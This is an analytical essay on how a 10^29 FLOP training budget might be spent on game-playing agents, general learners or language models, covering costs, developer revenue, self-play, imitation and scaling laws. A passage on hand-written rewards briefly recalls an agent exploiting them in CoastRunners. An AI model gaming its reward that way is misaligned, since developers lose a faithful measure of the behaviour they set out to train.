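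A language model learns how good its prediction was as soon as it sees the next token, so its horizon is around a second of experience. An agent that runs a business might wait a year to learn how good a decision was. For a network with 10^12 active parameters that handles ten tokens per second of experience, training on one second takes 6 × 10^13 FLOP, so the reference budget is enough for 1.7 × 10^15 seconds, or about 53 million years.

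| Horizon | Samples that 10^29 FLOP buys |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.7 × 10^15 |
| 1 hour | 4.6 × 10^11 |
| 1 year | 5.3 × 10^7 |

If the network needs about one sample per parameter, which is a rough assumption, it has more than enough at a horizon of one second, about half of what it needs at an hour, and far too few at a year. A long horizon also takes calendar time. Drug design scored by five-year clinical trials fails outright, because a 270-day run would end before the first result came in, no matter how many trials the developer paid for at once.

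The length of an episode can overstate the horizon. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, but OpenAI also rewarded its agents during the game for things like collecting gold and destroying towers, so they often got feedback on a choice within seconds or minutes. These rewards shorten the horizon but risk failing the test of the score, since the agent may start to pursue gold instead of winning. There is also a serious argument that a model which has already learned a lot from text needs few long episodes to become good at long tasks. Cotra considered ranges for the horizon transformative AI would require, from a second up to about 30 years, and gave weight to all of them.

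### Would the result repay the cost?

Grok 4's training cost about a dollar per 10^18 FLOP. At that price the reference run would cost $98 billion. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and four years of this would bring the price down to around $35 billion by 2029. The run repays its cost if

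extra revenue × margin > cost of the run + cost of the experiments behind it

Extra revenue is what the developer earns with the new system minus what it would have earned without it. In a competitive market, this includes revenue from customers who would otherwise have left for a rival.

Only language models earn close to the sums required. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year, and its president has testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026.

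Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show where its money goes. The breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* is partly the outlet's own estimate:

| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
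| Free access, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

In a year, serving customers fell from 44% of the compute bill to 27%, and at least two thirds now goes to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, by contrast, split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs.

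The final training run may be a very small part of a developer's compute spending. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, GPT-6 Astra's estimated 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion, or 2% of OpenAI's compute spending for 2026. At that share, a developer would have to spend $1.75 trillion a year on compute to put $35 billion into one run. That exceeds the world's capital spending on AI in 2026, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion. The reference run therefore requires either much higher compute spending or a developer willing to put far more of its compute into a single model.

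A language model would need about $53 billion in extra revenue to earn back a $35 billion training run. This assumes the margin Anthropic had in the first half of 2026, when it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. If the experiments cost as much as the run, the model would need $106 billion, about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August. That is a lot for one model that competitors may overtake within a year, but it's not absurd for companies whose revenue had more than tripled in eight months.

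The latest figures are less encouraging than the half-year ones. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, but revenue had grown almost two and a half times the quarter before. Nolan (2026) also stresses this slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.71 in the third, partly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead. The $567 million operating loss also includes $2 billion in charges for matching donations, which are unrelated to compute.

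Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. Half of that falls due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup these commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called compute the company's biggest business dilemma and warned that buying too much could overstretch it, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as a case study, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

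Game-playing agents have no comparable source of revenue. DeepMind never sold AlphaGo Zero or AlphaStar as a product. People around the world spend somewhat under $200 billion a year on video games, so a $35 billion agent would have to capture an implausible share of that by being a better opponent. A company can have other reasons to pay, such as prestige or methods it can use elsewhere. Those reasons were enough to justify a $10 million Go program, but they would have to be worth thousands of times more to justify a $35 billion agent.

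General learners have investors but hardly any customers. Ineffable Intelligence, the start-up of AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver, raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. Spent entirely on one training run at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, that would buy 10^27 FLOP, or 1% of the reference budget. A general learner that worked might be worth more than any language model, but its backers would have to pay most of the cost before finding out whether it worked.

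### Why the record passed from games to language

The tests can also be run on the past. Here is how the two domains looked in the middle of 2020, when language models took over the record for the largest run:

| Test | Players of Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving | Already at or above the level of top human players | Error still falling along a power law |
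| Enough to learn from | Unlimited play within one game | Hundreds of billions of tokens in use, trillions more in books |
| Score survives | Yes | Yes for prediction, loosely for usefulness |
| Parallel | Yes | Yes |
| Repays the cost | No product | Little revenue yet, many possible uses |

Games did at least as well as text on the score and on parallel work. They could also absorb the computation of the time, since GPT-3 took only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had three years before. The explanation must be something else, which may be commercial value, breadth of skill or predictable scaling.

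Commercial value explains why the gap between language models and game-playing systems has grown so large, but not how it began. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before it had a language product to sell, and revenue boomed only after it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Expected profit may have played a part, since OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. But if profit had decided which systems got the largest runs, the record holders of 2017 to 2019 should have been the systems that choose advertisements, which earned Google and Facebook far more than Go ever could. Revenue mattered more later, because nobody could have kept multiplying the budget for language models without it, and game-playing systems had no such income.

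Predictable scaling fits the dates much better. Kaplan and colleagues published their power laws in January 2020, and GPT-3 followed in May. The curves gave OpenAI a reason to expect that a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 would be worth the money, though many people expected it to be a waste. Even Gwern, who was more optimistic about scale than most, writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had thought the curves might start to bend by around 100 billion parameters. Still, a reliable curve only makes a bet safer. Nobody would have spent millions following an equally reliable curve for checkers openings, because the result wouldn't have been worth that much.

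This curve was worth following because it led to models with broad abilities. A single GPT-3, trained on one task, could translate, do simple arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies. DeepMind's Agent57 showed a kind of breadth too in March 2020, when it beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, but it trained a separate network for each game. A developer could use the same method for another game, but would have to pay to train a network that played only that game.

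OpenAI saw most of GPT-3's breadth only after paying to train the model. The company had an early hint in 2019, when GPT-2 managed some summarising and translation without special training, though not well. So breadth better explains what other developers did next than OpenAI's original decision.

In the most plausible account, each explanation applies to a different period. OpenAI turned towards language because GPT-2 showed hints of breadth, and it paid for a much larger model because of the power laws. GPT-3's skills then convinced others over the next two years, and from 2023 budgets rose because of revenue. The evidence for the first step is the weakest, because that step depends on what a few people at one company believed in 2019.

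The order matters for the other candidates. A game player with a clean scaling curve would be a serious candidate for 10^29 FLOP if such a curve had been enough. If breadth had to come first, the general learner is the stronger candidate of the two, because it is meant to learn many unrelated skills in one network. However, nobody has yet published a scaling curve for it that covers anything like the range Kaplan and colleagues had for text.

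## Sizing a game-playing agent

A game-playing agent can learn by playing against itself or by copying people. Self-play produced the record training runs of 2017 to 2019 and several agents that play better than any human, each limited to one game. Imitation has lately produced single networks that play hundreds of games, though often no better than a beginner. The reference budget of 10^29 FLOP would allow far more training of either kind than anyone has tried. Estimates of how much play it would take differ by a factor of more than 200, depending on which earlier agent the developer uses as a guide.

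### Self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out its training loop:

1. The network reads a position and outputs a probability for every legal move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
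2. Before each move, the program searches. It follows 800 lines of play, favouring moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions and that it has tried less often.
3. It picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one, and plays on until the game ends.
4. An update brings the network's forecast closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices.

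The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the forecast, z the result, p the network's move probabilities and π the share of the search that went to each move. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first impression. The network improves by copying them, which gives the next search a better start.

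| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Overtook | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 won, 72 drawn |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, after less than 2 hours | 90 won, 2 drawn, 8 lost |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | The version that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours | 60 won, 40 lost, against AlphaGo Zero |

Some chess programmers complained that the match conditions hampered Stockfish. In a longer match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

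DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games, and only 64 second-generation TPUs to update the network. Silver and colleagues give no FLOP total, but at their rated speed the 5,000 chips could have performed at most about 6 × 10^22 operations during the Go run. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each of the three games, using almost identical settings.

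OpenAI Five had to play Dota 2 without search. Each team sees only part of the map, a game takes about 20,000 decisions, and an agent typically has between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of 159 million parameters that picks an action directly, 7.5 times per second of play. Five copies control the five heroes on a team. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Training made actions more likely when they led to more reward than the network had predicted.

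OpenAI Five applied an existing method at a new scale. It learned from batches of up to 2.9 million time steps, trained for 180 days over ten months, and used 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, for its updates. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. OpenAI simplified the task by supporting only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and writing rules by hand for buying items.

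Much of the computation went into adapting the agent to changes in the game and in OpenAI's own code. The team altered the network more than 20 times and continued training each time instead of starting again. Afterwards it trained a new agent from scratch on the final version, using a fifth of the computation, and this agent won over 98% of its games against the original. A first attempt at a game can therefore use several times the FLOP needed to get the same result once the developer knows how.

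AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, began by copying human games and then trained in a league of 12 agents. The main agents practised against themselves and past members of the league, especially those that still beat them. The others, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general, because its purpose is to find flaws that the main agents then learn to fix. The October 2019 version ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official ladder.

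### Imitating recorded play

An imitating agent learns to predict what a person did next, given what was on the screen. This is pretraining with button presses in place of words, and it needs no score from the game. Gameplay videos are plentiful, but few of them record which buttons the player pressed.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia and several universities, gets around this by using videos in which the player shows a live picture of the gamepad in a corner of the screen. The team collected 71,000 hours of them. Their software finds the gamepad by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joysticks. In tests against recordings of the actual inputs, it got 96% of button frames right. The team discarded stretches in which the player did little, because an agent trained on everything learned to do nothing too often. They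 also covered the gamepad in the remaining 40,000 hours so that the agent couldn't read the inputs from the screen. These hours are spread unevenly over more than 1,000 games, with over 1,000 hours each for 15 games and less than ten each for hundreds of others.

The agent has about 500 million parameters. It sees a single frame and outputs the next 16 actions. Without further training, it completed a fair share of 30 short tasks in ten commercial games, including some with procedurally generated levels. To measure transfer, the team left one game out of training, then trained the agent on a limited amount of data from that game and compared it with a network trained only on that data. The largest relative gain was 52%, on combat tasks in a 3D role-playing game, compared with 25% on navigation and 5% on tasks specific to that game. The agent can't plan far ahead or follow instructions, and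 it has learned little about strategy games, which people rarely play with a gamepad.

ByteDance built Game-TARS by training a model that already understood text and images to use a keyboard and mouse. According to *Game-TARS* (2025), the training data total 526 billion tokens, about 230 billion of them from some 20,000 hours of play and most of the rest from general text and images. Many of the players thought aloud as they played, and the model learned from these commentaries when to stop and reason. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training the smaller version, which has 2.5 billion active parameters, took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

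More than 90% of the actions in such recordings repeat the one before, since a player who walks forward holds down the same key. A model can therefore score well by always repeating the previous action. To discourage this, ByteDance halved the weight of each further repetition in the training error. Accuracy over all actions fell from 59% to 47%, but accuracy when the player changed actions rose from 12% to 39%, and the model completed more tasks.

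On several hundred tasks in Minecraft, the smaller version succeeded 72% of the time at exploring and handling objects, 55% at crafting and 66% in combat. The best earlier agents managed 42%, 37% and 32%. The smaller version also beat GPT-5 and other general models of 2025 in most tests on a shooting game it hadn't trained on. It did better than human newcomers in two of four browser games, but that comparison favors the model because it uses the model's best result from at least five attempts and only a handful of people.

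In NitroGen's tests and the browser games, the game paused while the network chose its next action. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how scores on four benchmarks changed when the games ran without pauses. The score of Gamer, a system with an 8-billion-parameter network, fell 4.4 points to 29.5, while that of the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol fell 34.5 points to 17.6. A large network can therefore play real-time games worse than a small one simply because it responds more slowly.

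### What more computation buys

Players of chess and similar games measure strength in Elo points, and the Elo scale makes a simple test of scaling possible. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write a player's rating as

r = 400 × log₁₀(γ)

where γ is the player's strength. When two players meet, the first can expect a share γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂) of the points. If the rating rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in computation, strength follows a power law.

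Andy Jones found such a line in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained AlphaZero-style agents on Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board, at sizes from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On every board, ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation between the first signs of learning and perfect play. Strength therefore grows as C^1.25, where C is training computation, and an agent with twice its opponent's computation should win about 70% of the time. A developer can measure the line on small boards and use it to predict results on larger ones. Jones also found that ten times more training computation could replace about 15 times more search during play.

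Neumann and Gros found power laws of the same kind for Connect Four and Pentago. They calculated that the best-known game-playing agents had networks much too small for the computation spent on them. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes games in which larger networks played worse, apparently because they gave too much weight to common endgame positions and too little to the opening.

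Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman studied games played against the environment instead of an opponent in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A game's score can stay flat for a long time and then jump, so they replaced it with "intrinsic performance", the least computation with which a network of any size reaches that score. This measure followed power laws in network size and in the amount of play, in Procgen games and a simplified Dota 2. A longer delay between an action and its result mostly multiplied the computation needed, without changing the exponent. Because intrinsic performance is itself an amount of computation, developers can use the laws to choose how large a network to train, but not to predict what score a hundred times more computation would bring.

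Results for imitation are newer and cover a smaller range. In *Game-TARS*, success in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65% when the developers added 200 billion tokens from other games, and to 72% when they also added general data. Luo and colleagues summarise a study of 120 training set-ups, which found that more data improved play in the worlds it came from, and more variety improved play in related worlds but did little for distant ones. Early in training, the agents seemed to learn how to handle the controls, which helped everywhere. Later gains were limited to worlds similar to those they had trained on.

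Nobody has published a scaling curve for complex commercial games that spans several orders of magnitude of compute. Hex, Connect Four and Pentago are tiny in comparison, and extrapolating their curves to StarCraft II or beyond is a guess.

### The reference budget

A more modest plan than Kokotajlo's OmegaStar would train on the same 30,000 Steam games but spend only as much on each as DeepMind spent on AlphaStar, about 10^23 FLOP:

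30,000 × 10^23 FLOP = 3 × 10^27 FLOP

Training one agent per game with as much compute as AlphaStar had would use 3% of the budget, so each agent could have about 30 times that much. If the scaling trend measured in Hex held for these games, an agent trained with that much compute would beat the AlphaStar-sized one in about 79 of 80 matches.

The amount of play is harder to settle. A common figure for AlphaStar is 200 years, from DeepMind's January 2019 announcement. That was the maximum for a single agent in an early version, trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs. Even at full rated speed, those chips could have performed only about 8 × 10^21 operations. Combining 200 years with 10^23 FLOP therefore pairs the experience of one early agent with the compute of a whole project. At the early agent's rate, 10^23 FLOP would correspond to at least 2,500 years of play.

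Other agents needed much more. If a game of chess takes an hour, AlphaZero's 44 million games amount to 5,000 years. OpenAI put OpenAI Five's experience at 45,000 years. The figures in Berner and colleagues roughly support this. A million time steps a second, each covering 0.133 seconds of play, would come to 66,000 years in 180 days, but OpenAI didn't run at full scale throughout.

The table gives the consequences for 30,000 games. The last two columns show the largest single network that 10^29 FLOP could train on that much play, at 7.5 actions a second and 8 FLOP per parameter per token (6 for the update and 2 for playing). An agent that receives the game state as a compact list might need one token per action, while NitroGen's network turns each picture into 256 tokens.

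| Years of play per game | Total years | Copies running for 270 days in real time | Parameters, 1 token per action | Parameters, 256 tokens per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one early AlphaStar agent) | 6 million | 8 million | 9 trillion | 34 billion |
| 5,000 (AlphaZero, chess) | 150 million | 200 million | 350 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 45,000 (OpenAI Five) | 1.35 billion | 1.8 billion | 39 billion | 150 million |

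If an agent needs little play per game, the compute budget allows a very large model. But an agent that learns from the screen and needs as much practice at every game as OpenAI Five needed at Dota 2 could have only 150 million parameters, about as many as OpenAI Five had for that one game. Most games on Steam are easier than Dota 2, which makes the upper rows more plausible. An agent that carries skills from one game to the next would also need less practice at each.

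Training by imitation on the same budget would run out of recordings. A network with 10 trillion active parameters could use 1.7 × 10^15 tokens. At Game-TARS's rate of about 12 million tokens per hour of play, that is 140 million hours, or 2,000 times as much gamepad video as the NitroGen team found. In 2022, OpenAI trained a small network to work out key presses from the frames before and after them, then used it to label some 70,000 hours of ordinary Minecraft video. That method could greatly increase the supply, but it has mostly been used for one game. An agent that only imitates is also unlikely to play much better than the people it copies, so a run of this size would probably start with imitation and continue with reinforcement learning.

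### Running the games

In the Dota project, the ordinary processors that ran the game, the chips that updated the network and the chips that chose the agents' actions each accounted for about 30% of the total cost. If a developer has too few ordinary processors, the training chips must either wait for new play or reuse old play. In OpenAI's tests, using each piece of play two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. Training on play that was only a few minutes out of date also slowed learning considerably.

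OpenAI ran its games at about half their normal speed, because each machine could then hold slightly more than twice as many. It sent off each half-minute of play without waiting for the game to end. It also gave the agent lists of numbers instead of pictures, because drawing every frame would have multiplied the project's cost.

A run of 10^29 FLOP in 270 days would take about 11 million H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. Nvidia's standard server has 112 processor cores for every eight H100s, so these chips would come with about 150 million cores. With one copy of a game per core, the 8 million copies in the first row fit easily. The second row needs slightly more cores than there are, and the third needs 12 times as many. Games that must render images are a further problem, because the H100 has very little graphics hardware.

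Purpose-built simulators avoid most of this. Megaverse, which Aleksei Petrenko and colleagues published in 2021, produces over a million observations a second on one machine with eight graphics chips, so about 60 such machines could match the output of the 8 million copies. However, Megaverse draws simple scenes, and a commercial game would need rewriting to run that way.

Many games also tie their physics to the computer's clock. NitroGen's software takes control of that clock so that a developer can step through an unmodified game frame by frame. To check that this doesn't distort the game, the team replayed recorded button presses with and without pauses, and the replays drifted from the original equally fast. This method doesn't work for online games whose clocks run on the publisher's servers. Those matches can't be sped up, so the only way to gather experience faster is to run more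 of them at once.

Getting permission to use games may be harder than getting them to run fast. Game licences often forbid automated play. DeepMind worked with Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, and Valve added a function to Dota 2 that let OpenAI read the state of the game quickly. An AI developer can't easily repeat such arrangements with the thousands of companies behind 30,000 games. With only 1,000 games, the training would have less variety, and the developer would have to use 10^26 FLOP on each game, 1,000 times what AlphaStar used.

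One answer is to make the games. Luo and colleagues describe Game2Player, in which one AI agent adapts browser games for training while others test them by playing. The system produced 568 working environments with 3,436 tasks. Training a model on 307 hours of play from these environments raised its average progress on a separate set of games from 30% to 53%. The games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and 568 is far fewer than 30,000, but the method doesn't require a publisher's permission for games whose code is free to use.

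### Getting a signal to learn from

Many games give no reward until the player has completed a long series of correct actions. An agent that starts by acting at random never gets that far, so its score stays at zero and training has nothing to reinforce. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard example because early agents couldn't even reach its first key.

This is less of a problem in self-play, because one of two equally bad players still wins. OpenAI tested this by basing an agent's reward only on whether it won or lost. The agent reached 155 on the team's rating scale, where a simple scripted program scores about 105 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. It learned, but more slowly than an agent that also earned points for gold and kills.

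Most games on Steam have no opponent to provide such a signal. A developer can write intermediate rewards by hand, as OpenAI did, but would have to do this 30,000 times and check that the agent can't exploit any of the rewards as it did in CoastRunners. The developer can also reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, or restart it from promising points it has already reached, as Uber's Go-Explore did to get through *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018.

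Starting from imitation seems the most practical approach for a large collection of games. In OpenAI's Minecraft project, an agent that learned from video and then trained with reinforcement learning made diamond tools in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts. An agent that started reinforcement learning from scratch earned almost no reward. Gamer also improved with reinforcement learning after imitation. On two quests kept out of its training, its success rate rose from 34% to 80% on one and from 48% to 84% on the other. Both quests belong to a game it had practised, so these results are not evidence that it could learn a new game equally well.

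### Circles and blind spots

Many games have strategies that beat each other in a cycle. In StarCraft II, an early attack beats a player who invests everything in the economy, a careful defence beats the early attack, and the investor outgrows the careful defender. An agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through these strategies forever. It then has a good win rate against last week's version but loses to one from last month, so a developer needs to keep old versions and test against them regularly.

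OpenAI's remedy of playing 20% of games against older versions takes little compute, while AlphaStar's league is more thorough but takes more. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are widest among players of middling skill and narrow towards perfect play. If so, a varied population matters most in the middle of training, and an agent that gets past this stage can manage with fewer opponents.

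Superhuman players can still have weaknesses that their usual opponents never expose. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Their program was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo fails to recognise is in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

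KataGo's rating did not reflect this flaw. A developer has to look for such flaws by training attackers like AlphaStar's exploiters. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three ways of making Go programs more robust, and newly trained attackers beat all three. OpenAI Five may have had a milder version of the problem, since 29 teams won a total of 42 public games against it just after it had beaten the world champions. A rare flaw hardly matters for entertainment, but it matters a great deal if the developer wants to use the agent's methods in applications with real opponents.

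### One network for many games

When one network trains on several games, improvement at one can damage another. The updates pull the same parameters in different directions, and a game with large scores can outweigh one with small scores. Comparing the shared network on each game with a network trained only on that game shows the damage, which an average over all games can hide.

Developers reduce the interference by mixing the games in every batch, putting their scores on a common scale, and training specialists for the shared network to copy. The last method adds little work when the specialists already exist. In a study of browser games by Luo and colleagues, a model that had copied players of two or three games succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts at the easiest task in two new games. No agent, including this model, finished the next task within the time allowed.

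Imitation learning gives some reason for optimism, because Game-TARS got better at Minecraft when it also learned from other games. But NitroGen's gains were mostly in combat and navigation, and nearly vanished for rules specific to one game. The general skills hoped for from OmegaStar may therefore be mostly using controls, moving around and interpreting images, and it would still have to learn each game's rules separately. No experiment has come near 30,000 games, and transfer between games might look different at that scale.

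### The ceiling

Matches between a superhuman agent and its earlier versions become less informative once both sides play nearly perfectly. AlphaZero drew 72 of its first 100 games with Stockfish, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in chess compress rating differences. In Hex, Jones's curves flattened once the agents played perfectly.

An agent needs more compute to reach its ceiling in a harder game, but the returns on that compute are small. Jones found that each extra row and column on a Hex board raised the computation needed for perfect play about sevenfold. A millionfold increase, from 10^23 to 10^29 FLOP, would therefore allow perfect play on a board only about seven rows and columns larger. Agents would reach the ceiling far sooner in most single-player games, since an agent that finishes a game reliably can only learn to finish it faster.

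The budget of 10^29 FLOP is large enough to train superhuman players for thousands of games, provided the developer can run and score those games. Access to the games is likely to become a problem well before the compute runs out. If the developer gets that access, much of the last thirtyfold increase in compute per game would go into improvements that no human player could notice.

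## Sizing a language model trained on text

A language model learns from existing text, without a simulator, an opponent or a hand-written reward, so the developer's main decision is how to divide the computation between a larger model and more text. Under the best-known rule, 10^29 FLOP would train a model with 29 trillion parameters on 580 trillion tokens, about twice the standard estimate of all the usable public text that people have written. A larger model can make up for most of the missing text, but it costs more to run for customers, as OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.5 showed in 2025.

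### Larger models or more text

Kaplan and colleagues proposed the first rule in 2020, along with their power laws. They concluded that a developer with ten times more computation should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed this rule for about two years. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, yet both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, no more than GPT-3.

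Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and looked for the best split in three ways. They tried many model sizes at each of nine fixed budgets and noted which size had the lowest error. They also took the lowest error that any model had reached at each amount of compute. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

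error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and E is the lowest possible loss. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small, and the third is the loss added when there is too little text. All three methods indicated that model size and the amount of text should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times as much computation, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

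Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured the error at points during training. A model partway through a long schedule hasn't settled yet, so its error is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there. This biased the comparison toward larger models. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

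Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by spending Gopher's computation on a model a quarter of the size, with more than four times the text. This model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. The ratio of 20 became the rule of thumb. For the reference budget it gives

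10^29 = 6 × N × 20N, so N ≈ 2.9 × 10^13 parameters and D ≈ 5.8 × 10^14 tokens

If Kaplan's rule had been right, the supply of text would hardly be a constraint. Scaling up from GPT-3 by that rule gives a model with 1.8 quadrillion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens, less text than Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is much less certain at this scale than at Chinchilla's, since the reference budget is about 170,000 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, extrapolated to this budget, gives 7.5 trillion parameters and over 2 quadrillion tokens. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the formula had been fitted incorrectly, and their corrected version gives a ratio close to those from Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. Other developers have measured different ratios on their own data. Meta's tests for the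 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the largest in that family, pointed to about 40.

### Why developers depart from the rule

Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest training error for a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this is all it does. A developer with customers has a second bill to pay:

total FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

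A smaller model costs less to serve, and training it on extra text, which developers call overtraining, can make up for some of the lost size. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter version had about 210 per parameter, because overtraining takes more compute as models grow.

Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, or sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter. Sparsity gives a developer a larger model for the same computation, but training the extra parameters takes more text. The best ratio of tokens to active parameters isn't well established, so the table's assumption of 120 for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters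 is a rough guess.

| Way of spending 10^29 FLOP | Active parameters | Training tokens | Multiple of the usable text (300 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 1,800 trillion | 9 trillion | 0.03 |
| All the usable text | 56 trillion | 300 trillion | 1 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 29 trillion | 580 trillion | 1.9 |
| Sparse, one eighth active | 12 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 4.7 |
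| Overtrained tenfold | 9 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 6.1 |

Both modern practices therefore worsen the shortage of text. A developer that wants a model it can serve cheaply needs several times more text than one that only wants the lowest error.

### The stock of usable text

The figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Researchers still rely on it in 2026. Villalobos and colleagues started with Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion web pages. A page holds around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens for the index.

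They then corrected for quality and repetition. Much of the web is too poor to train on, and filtering experiments suggested that 10% to 40% of it is good enough. But a model can train on the same text more than once, which they counted as increasing the stock up to fivefold. A fifth of 510 trillion, used three times, is about 300 trillion, which is roughly their result. They expected the stock to grow slowly, to around 400 trillion by 2028.

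This estimate replaced a much lower one from 2022, when the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The group raised its estimate after other researchers found that training on carefully filtered web pages could work as well as training on books and scientific papers, and that repeated text was more useful than the group had assumed.

The rule of 20 requires 580 trillion tokens, which is within the interval but well above its middle. That is also 16 times the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba reported for Qwen3 in 2025, one of the largest datasets any developer has disclosed. Collecting most of the web and filtering it to that standard would be a large project in itself.

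### Reading the same text again

The 300 trillion tokens already include repetition, so a developer can't count it twice. Without repeats, there are about 100 trillion tokens of usable text, and the reference run would go through them almost six times.

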